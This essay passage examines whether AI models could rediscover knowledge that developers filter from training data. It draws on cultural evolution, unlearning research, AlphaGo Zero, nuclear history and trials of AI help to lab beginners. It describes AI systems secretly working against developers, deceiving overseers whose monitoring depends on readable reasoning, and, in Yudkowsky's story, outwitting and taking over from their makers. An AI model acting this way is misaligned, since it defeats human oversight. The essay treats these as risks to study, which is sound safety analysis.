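Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), replies that Pope explains only how people pass ideas on. Progress also requires people to judge which ideas are good and build on them. Byrnes points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. He compares new evidence in the experimental sciences to fuel, and judgment to the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement,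 and sometimes the data they need is already in papers that nobody has analysed well.

This is a strong argument against the view that a model can never go beyond its training data. It matters less when the missing knowledge consists of observations that aren't in the remaining data, because even a model with good judgment needs evidence to reason from.

### Henrich on AI

Henrich has been more tentative than Pope about what cultural evolution implies for AI. In a 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel suggested that AI systems would be extraordinary cultural learners because they could copy everything they know, share it without words, and run in enormous numbers. Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the "collective brain", his term for the problem-solving ability of a connected population.

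Henrich also questioned whether a population of nearly identical AI systems would have enough of the accidents and shocks that lead people to innovate. Many human innovations began as chance meetings or copying mistakes, and shocks such as wars and pandemics force people to try new things. He wondered, too, how developers would deal with running out of training data, but said he had no strong opinions on these questions.

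Henrich's 2004 model of Tasmania helps explain the worry about sameness. If copying is exact, α, the typical loss in copying, is zero. The critical number of learners is then e^(−0.577), or about 0.56, so a single learner is enough to keep a skill from decaying. But if the copies hardly vary, β, the variation between learners, is also close to zero, and skill hardly improves. Henrich suggested running many different variants, which would raise β.

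So AI systems could largely avoid losing knowledge, which is half of what went wrong for isolated human groups. Henrich didn't address the separate question of whether AI systems could regain knowledge that a developer had removed.

### What is hard to rediscover

Roger addresses the fourth premise directly in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. He is mainly concerned with early AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which might secretly work against their developers. He sorts information by how hard it would be for such a system to recover:

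| | Roger's examples | Would removal help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Very hard to rediscover** | Biology, especially virology; most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it | Probably, even if the AI can reason well without showing its work |
| **Feasible with enough thinking** | Known types of software flaw; persuasion strategies; ways for an AI to gain power | Very likely, if people monitor the AI's written reasoning |
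| **Impossible to remove reliably** | Harmful uses of permitted knowledge; anything the AI reads or works out during a task | No, so developers need other safeguards |

Removal can help with the middle group because the model then has to work out, for example, how to deceive its overseers, instead of recalling a method it has memorized. Models in 2024 did their longer reasoning in text that people could read. Removal helps in this way only as long as that text remains a good guide to what the model is doing.

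Roger illustrates the harmful use of permitted knowledge with a model that helps students in capture-the-flag contests, which are practice exercises in breaking into computers. Helping a criminal takes the same knowledge as helping a student, so a developer can't remove one ability and keep the other.

Roger doesn't explain at length why virology belongs in the first group, but a plausible reason is that evolution could have gone differently, so people can learn many facts about living things only by observing them. Similarly, nobody can work out the names of a company's managers from general knowledge. Software is easier to work out, because people designed it on principles that a model has also learned, and a computer can often show at once whether a guess is right.

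An example shows how much that feedback matters. Suppose a procedure depends on 30 details and a model guesses each correctly 80% of the time. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.8^30, or about 0.12%. If the model learns only at the end whether the whole procedure worked, and guesses every detail again each time, it needs about 800 complete attempts on average. If it can check each detail separately, it needs about 38 guesses in total. So if checking is slow, a model could know most of a subject and still need a long time to put that knowledge to use.

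Roger excludes superintelligent systems because the last group in the table grows as models improve. A better reasoner can work out more for itself and learn more from whatever it reads. He expects removing knowledge to help during the period when AI first becomes both very useful and very dangerous, but to fail against systems far beyond human ability. These are his judgments from 2024 rather than measurements, and he doesn't say when the protection would end.

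### Buying time

The 2023 post *On excluding dangerous information from training* makes a similarly limited claim. Its author, who has a background in cybersecurity, proposes leaving out material such as records of specific software flaws, techniques for exploiting them and the tools attackers use. The post says this wouldn't significantly reduce the risk from superintelligence. The author hopes it would gain time for safety research, and less dangerous AI systems could help with some of that research.

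On this account, a model without the material could make up for the gap in two ways. It could find and learn the material on its own, for instance on the internet, or it could invent the techniques itself without knowing what defences people had built. In 2023 the author thought that models given the material would become dangerous before models without it could do either. Models now routinely work as agents with web access, so finding the material is no longer much of an obstacle unless the developer also restricts what the model can read. The case that withholding gains time therefore depends mostly on how hard the techniques are to invent.

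The post also argues that an imperfect filter would suffice, because models need many examples to learn anything. The small-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a reason for caution about this claim, since 1% exposure during pretraining was enough for later training to build on.

One commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, and careless users would put it online. The author answered that programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not most of what an attacker knows, so the developer could leave in the part they need. The commenter was persuaded. The exchange supports the third premise for security, but it also means that a filtered model would still know what common software weaknesses look like.

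### Missing everything and missing one subject

The stranded explorers lacked nearly everything the local people knew, whereas a model trained without virology lacks one subject and still has the chemistry, cell biology, medicine and statistics around it. The human evidence is mostly about the first, much broader kind of ignorance. Boyd and colleagues claim that nobody is smart enough to acquire *all* the information needed to live in a given habitat. Someone could accept that and still think a clever person could work out any one missing piece.

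The Arctic example depends on the newcomer having many urgent problems at once. A newcomer with only one gap in knowledge can put all available effort into filling it.

A model can also infer withheld knowledge from related facts. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance or direction from known places. Every known place was at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained small random errors. None of the statements gave the real name of a coded city. Afterwards, the model could often say which city a code name stood for, which country it was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

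Three exact distances are enough to locate a point on a globe, so the hints together determined the answer even though none of them gave it directly. Treutlein and colleagues compare this to a developer deleting a dangerous fact but leaving indirect evidence of it in, for example, descriptions of standard laboratory methods.

Their experiment was easier than real rediscovery because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect it to a new label, whereas a model trained without a subject has no existing knowledge of it to connect. The method was also unreliable. In another task, the model failed to learn some of the mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared them, so this kind of inference seems to improve in more capable models.

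A reader of Roger's post suggested that if someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the rest of its knowledge might constrain what was missing so closely that a little fine-tuning could restore it. Roger replied that if the information is that easy to restore, an attacker or the model itself might restore it, so nobody should regard it as safely gone.

### The closest human case

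The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, are a better human comparison than the explorers, because they lost a few technologies but kept the rest of their culture. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) dates the loss earlier than Boyd and colleagues do. The Inughuit already had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears when a British expedition met them in 1818, so an epidemic in the 1820s can't have been the original cause, and they must have gone without these things for more than 40 years.

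The Inughuit still knew how to live in the Arctic. One of the roughly 16 migrants who arrived in the 1860s later recalled that his people had adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own. The Inughuit's failure to rebuild the kayak is more striking because they had nearly all the related skills.

However, missing knowledge may not be the whole explanation. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* (2018) lists kayaks among several technologies that required wood, and driftwood reached the area only occasionally. European ships with wood to trade had been visiting for decades by the 1860s, so the migrants may have arrived when kayaks had become easier to build. But a shortage of wood can't explain everything, because the same migrant said that his people also taught the Inughuit to build snow houses with a long entrance tunnel, which takes only snow. He was speaking in 1903,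 about 40 years later, and may have exaggerated what the newcomers contributed.

There were also very few Inughuit. Hastrup and colleagues cite a count of 140 in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s. A group that small, busy feeding its families, could not make the thousands of attempts that a model can make to fill a gap in its knowledge.

Henrich told Patel that Americans whose same-sex parent held a patent in a narrow field, such as synthetic adhesives, were nine times as likely to patent in that field themselves. Other inventors share most of the same education and culture, so exposure to a particular subject seems to matter. But Henrich reads this as evidence about where people direct their efforts, and it doesn't show that other inventors would have failed in that field had they tried.

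### How defenders can answer

The best answer is to withhold only knowledge that a model can't infer from related information. A model can identify a city from its distances to other places because only one location fits them all, but general chemistry doesn't determine the properties of a particular virus in the same way. Roger's distinction between virology and software flaws is therefore more useful than a general claim that models can't rediscover things.

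Developers could also widen the gap by removing neighbouring material that contains hints. Roger warns that a filter strict enough to stop a large model from guessing might also make it worse at legitimate work in nearby subjects. The developer would also have to get the filter right on the first full-sized model, because trials on small models only partly predict how it will perform. He suggests training a base model without specialized knowledge and then adding selected fields for particular uses, so that most copies could go without subjects that only a few users need.

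A model with a wide enough gap in its knowledge would be in something like Burke's position at Cooper Creek, the kind of situation where the human evidence for a lasting limit is strongest. But a model that ignorant of biology would be of little use to most biologists, so the developer would have to give them a different one.

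## The case that strong reasoning fills the gap

Other people expect a good enough reasoner to rebuild whatever knowledge a developer withholds. A model with one subject missing still has the rest of science to work from, so they needn't claim that it could rebuild that subject from nothing. They think people have drawn only a small part of the conclusions that existing science supports, and that a better reasoner would draw more.

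### Physics from a few frames of video

The boldest version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. When the flickering stops, they have 4,194,304 bits that seem to form a grid.

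After years of work, one of the two leading theories is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives, and the objects have moved slightly. A third shows how their motion is changing. Physicists predict the fifth almost exactly. The grids are frames of a video from aliens who are not very intelligent and whose computer is simulating our universe. Humanity eventually outwits them, after half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

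The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, but thinks the limit is very high. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, and on average each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one possibility from about a million, and 266 could pick one from 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

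But most of those bits add very little information. If one pixel of an apple is red, its neighbour probably is too. Yudkowsky himself points out that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit unrelated to a quantity provides no information about it.

His story also gives the reasoners more help than the webcam example suggests. They start with all of human mathematics and physics and have ten years to think about each frame. Before they take over, they get onto the aliens' internet and read some of their physics papers, learning far more from them than the aliens had. They also trick an alien into doing physical work for them. So even these geniuses rely on other people's experiments when they need to act in the aliens' world.

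### One apple, many theories

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 with a post on whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from video of a falling apple. titotal agrees that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the AI could notice that points near the middle of the red patch had moved further than points near its edge, and infer that the patch was a solid, three-dimensional object. With a third frame, it could detect acceleration. Each later frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

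But many theories could explain the apple's fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate until something stops them. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires a body outside the picture about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, so an AI that had never heard of the Earth would find it one of the less plausible theories.

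Filming two apples would make Newton's theory look even worse, because they fall side by side without visibly moving closer together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives roughly a tenth of this distance because of an error in the acceleration, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as that force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

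Choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's takes even finer measurements, such as those showing a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. titotal also admits to tricking readers with the post's pictures of an apple and some grass, which are computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

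The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would be somewhere on the AI's list of hypotheses. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would think it fairly likely, and shows convincingly that a few frames couldn't justify that. Someone can propose the right theory with few observations, and *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity as an example. But Einstein started with centuries of inherited physics, and it took measurements to show that he was right.

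A model with a gap in its knowledge could be in a similar position. It might list 50 possibilities for a missing fact about a virus, including the true one, and still need an observation to tell which is true. But titotal concedes that no real AI would have as little to go on as one that had seen two or three pictures. A model that lacks one subject still has an enormous number of observations from others, and some of them may settle the question.

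### Learning Go without human games

The game of Go provides a real example of a machine rebuilding a large body of human knowledge. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. It had learned partly from records of expert human games. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that had never seen a human game. It started with random moves and improved by repeating four steps:

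1. A neural network takes a position and estimates how good each move is and who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The move it chooses is usually much better than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules determine a winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search program's choices and the actual result. The next search then starts from better estimates.

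Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch, the second time with a larger network:

| Training time | Games against itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| About 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master was trained in the same way as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. To test the value of human examples more directly, the researchers also trained a copy of the smaller network to predict expert moves. This copy played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours.

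AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people had learned about Go over thousands of years, including common sequences of corner moves, some of which it later dropped in favour of new ones. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Looking ahead remained essential even after all this practice. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so the version with search would win practically every time.

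### Why exact rules and quick feedback mattered

DeepMind withheld human strategy from AlphaGo Zero but gave it a perfect description of the game. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied, including the legal moves, the scoring and the fact that rotating the board changes nothing. The program could work out exactly what position any series of moves would produce. If the rules it was given had contained an error, it would have learned to play the wrong game.

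AlphaGo Zero also got feedback quickly. During the three-day run, it finished about 19 games a second, and each one ended with a definite winner. If each game had been a laboratory experiment lasting a day, running all 4.9 million in a row would have taken more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still have needed about 13 years.

Breaking encryption is the dangerous capability most like Go, because a computer can check whether a proposed attack recovers the hidden message. Some of the work in a cyberattack is similar if the attacker can practise on a copy of the target software. But nobody can write down exact rules for what a virus does in a human body, so AlphaGo Zero is much weaker evidence that a model could rebuild withheld virology by reasoning.

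### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret American project came closer to testing that kind of gap, because it withheld one body of knowledge from people who could read nearly everything related to it. In spring 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the next, unidentified country that might want a bomb.

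The National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the project, names the physicists as David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both recent PhDs. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had planned for one year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work. Nobody built the weapon, but the laboratory judged the design credible, and James Frank, a senior weapons designer there, later told them it would have worked.

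The laboratory was careful to withhold secret information from the physicists. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they couldn't judge from its members' expressions whether they were on the right track. Even so, their report mentions possible leaks of secret information both at the laboratory and in published sources. A developer who filters training data faces the same problem of stray hints.

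This is good evidence that talented people can work around a gap in their knowledge, but the physicists still relied on inherited knowledge. They pointed out that, unlike the scientists who built the first bombs, they knew a bomb was possible and had a large literature on the relevant physics and engineering published since 1945. They could also use the laboratory's computers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

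Knowing that something is possible isn't enough, as the Polar Inuit's loss of kayaks shows. But the Livermore physicists also had a library full of closely related results and salaries that let them spend years on the problem. A model whose training data had one subject filtered out would be in a position more like the physicists' than the Inuit's.

The experiment also suggests that withholding information can delay people without stopping them. The delay is less useful against a faster reasoner. For example, a model that worked 50 times as fast as one person (an invented figure) would do three person-years of thinking in about three weeks.

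Although Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, a more advanced type, without testing. A design is also only part of the work, and National Security Archive researchers still regard access to nuclear material as the biggest barrier to a new country getting the bomb.

### Culture among copies

Supporters of the reasoning view can also accept that individuals rediscover little, but argue that an AI system needn't work as an individual. Many copies of a model could divide a problem, share what they found and build a culture of their own.

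In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) develops this idea for future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. A company that wants another excellent engineer today has to find or train one, which can take decades. It could instead copy an AI engineer, including practical skills the engineer could never put into words. Specialized copies could work on different problems and pass what they learned back to a central model. Patel expects this to speed up cultural evolution, as he later suggested to Henrich, though he gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

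Henrich's formula for Tasmania gives a sense of how much perfect transfer could matter. Without copying losses (α = 0), average skill changes each generation by

change = β(0.577 + ln N)

where β is the variation between learners. Copying needn't even be perfect for a lone learner to improve, because the critical population stays below one as long as α is less than 0.577β. The table compares copies that vary as much as human learners with copies that vary a tenth as much. The gains are in units of the human β.

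| Number of copies | Gain with human variation | Gain with a tenth of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.4 |

In Henrich's model, a thousand Tasmanians would have lost 1.5 units of the harder skill per generation, while a thousand AI copies with the same variation, but no loss when they learn from each other, would gain 7.5. Adding copies soon brings smaller returns, and doubling that gain would take about 1.8 million of them. Sharing improvements twice as often would double the gain per year without extra copies, so how quickly copies share improvements may matter more than how many there are.

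The formula is generous to a lone learner, because it assumes that when copying loses nothing, experiments help slightly more than they hurt on average. That may be reasonable for software, since a copy can save the old version and return to it whenever a change makes things worse.

In some experiments, artificial populations have accumulated knowledge. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, 2024) reports that agents that learned partly from earlier generations and partly by themselves did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. This held whether agents passed on knowledge within their context or learned it into their weights. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, found that cumulative culture arose when environmental pressure, limits on the agents' thinking and shared artifacts reinforced one another. Without that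 combination, the societies collapsed or stopped building on what they had, and greater scale, intelligence or creativity wasn't enough to produce cumulative culture.

### Whether copies think alike

The right-hand column of the table shows how much the sameness that worried Henrich could reduce gains. A million copies with a tenth of the human variation gain less per generation than ten copies with the full human variation.

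Language models do repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company once produced exactly the same motto for a social media page.

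These scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement for a phone case. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

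Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other comparisons, but most of these appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once. So the models could produce less common ideas but rarely settled on one. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that people could raise β without building a new model. However, metaphors are very different from scientific hypotheses, and this experiment doesn't provide a value for β.

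Running many copies of a model can also make up for some of their similarity. If an idea comes up in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts produces it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. More copies won't help if none of them would ever produce the idea.

In his interview with Patel, Henrich also worried that a practice copied too faithfully may stop working a decade later, when everything around it has changed. Patel suggested that models' hallucinations, the false statements they make with confidence, might lead to inventions the way people's lucky mistakes do. Henrich thought there might be a way to use them, but that people perhaps hadn't found it yet.

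### Knowledge that copies can't share

Henrich's formula assumes that learners can tell who is best. If they can't, and each imitates someone at random, the expert's advantage disappears and a million AI copies gain no more per generation than one. With AlphaGo Zero, it was always possible to find out which of two versions was better by having them play each other. AI copies with competing theories about a virus would have to test them on the virus itself or find published results that show which is right.

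Pooling what the copies know can't replace an observation that none of them has. titotal compares raw data without useful information to a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. A million such photographs would be no better. Patel accepts a version of this point. Borrowing an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, he says planning inside a company needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market.

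AI copies trying to rebuild a missing part of biology would often have to test their ideas with a laboratory experiment. They could plan it quickly and all learn from the result at once, but the cells would still take just as long to grow.

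## The case that hands-on practice matters more than either

Someone has to carry out the experiments that a model plans. People who hold the third view think this hands-on work limits the development of physical weapons more than a model's knowledge or reasoning does, because it takes tacit knowledge, scarce materials and months of repeated trials. Even a model that recalled every published paper and reasoned well about all of them could leave its user with most of the work to do.

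### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that crucial parts of the skill of designing nuclear weapons exist only in people. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training anyone, those parts would be lost, and a country that later wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them to some extent rather than copy them. Opponents of nuclear disarmament often argue that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi disagreed, though they called the loss of skill uninvention only in a qualified sense, since the textbooks would remain.

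Writing in The Independent, they pointed out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had also underrated practical skill. The physicists expected that producing plutonium or enriched uranium would be difficult and that turning it into an atomic bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists hadn't foreseen.

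The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment only had to design a bomb, not make one. Britain's experience of making one also fits the argument that hands-on practice matters. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took almost six years from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, compared with a little over two years at Los Alamos. But Britain had less money and had to build its own reactors, so missing skill can explain only part of the difference.

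Losing the skill wouldn't by itself make disarmament permanent. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats that loss as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, institutions and expertise.

### The material that the United States forgot how to make

The United States accidentally lost some of its own nuclear know-how. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then stopped. Years later, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more to refurbish the W76 but no longer knew how to make it. According to a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, quoted by Fox News, the agency had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left.

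The Government Accountability Office found that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration spent $69 million on problems producing Fogbank. In May 2009, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that all the problems with the material were over.

Fogbank shows that even a rich government can forget how to make something it depends on. But the missing knowledge may not have been tacit, because the agency had also failed to write things down. Better records might have prevented much of the trouble. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes further and blames bad management rather than a lack of expertise, and GAO did find that the agency had failed to carry out its plan for reducing this risk. Recovery took a year and $69 million, which is modest for a nuclear power but would probably stop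 a small group.

### Soviet factories that had the instructions

Nuclear weapons also require uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. Biological weapons start from living things and fairly ordinary equipment, so skill is a larger part of the barrier to making them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and concluded that bioweapons programmes are slow, expensive and usually disappointing.

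One case in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* comes close to an experiment on written knowledge. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and its staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings took three more years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

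Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no individual can hold all the tacit knowledge in a project like this. Some of it belongs to one person, who may not notice doing anything special, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team splits up. Secrecy makes both kinds harder to pass on, because a covert programme has to limit who talks to whom. In an earlier article for *International Security*, she found similar obstacles in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons.

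Stepnogorsk is better evidence than Fogbank, because the factory had the written instructions and still failed. But the Soviet Union wanted a reliable weapon in industrial quantities. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, says that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, the history of state programmes makes the task look harder than it would be for an attacker with smaller aims. The Stepnogorsk staff also had nobody to ask until the visitors arrived, whereas a beginner today can ask a model questions all day.

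### What models know about laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, consists of questions a virologist might take to a more experienced colleague, such as why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

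That result made it hard to maintain that models know only what is in textbooks. Still, o3 got more than half the questions wrong, and experts had written those questions, whereas a beginner may not know which details to mention or may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Developers were still using the test in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described it as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

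### The trial with 153 beginners

The research organisation Active Site tested whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

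Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three, which resemble stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

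| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

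Other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. An analysis added after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is likely, while a fivefold one looks very unlikely for these models and users.

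Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A post by one of the trial's leaders for the evaluation group METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. A different result could raise them again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

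More than half of the internet-only group completed the cell task, though researchers had expected beginners to struggle without a mentor. Growing cells takes sterile technique and an eye for whether they look healthy, so the result is some evidence against the view that practical skill needs a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so watching someone work seems to convey some of what written advice leaves out.

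In a smaller study at Los Alamos, the group with AI also did better. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study can't show how either group would have done without that help.

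### Bad plans or unskilled hands

A low success rate in a laboratory doesn't prove that people failed because they lacked hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It looks at the DNA task, which begins with choosing which pieces to join and by what method, a choice someone can make entirely on a computer.

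In the AI group, 60 people got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to succeed, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks give a different breakdown:

| What happened in the last attempt | People |
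|---|---|
| Wrong pieces | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | 4 |
| Right plan, but the work failed | 17 |
| Success | 12 |

About two-thirds of the failures (31 of 48) involved a plan that couldn't have worked. The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage. Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

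This weakens the trial as evidence that hands-on practice matters most. Much of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a lack of knowledge or sound reasoning, both of which better models can supply. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so practical skill was still a barrier.

The trial's models are also well out of date. Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. They got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last weeks. All the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit.

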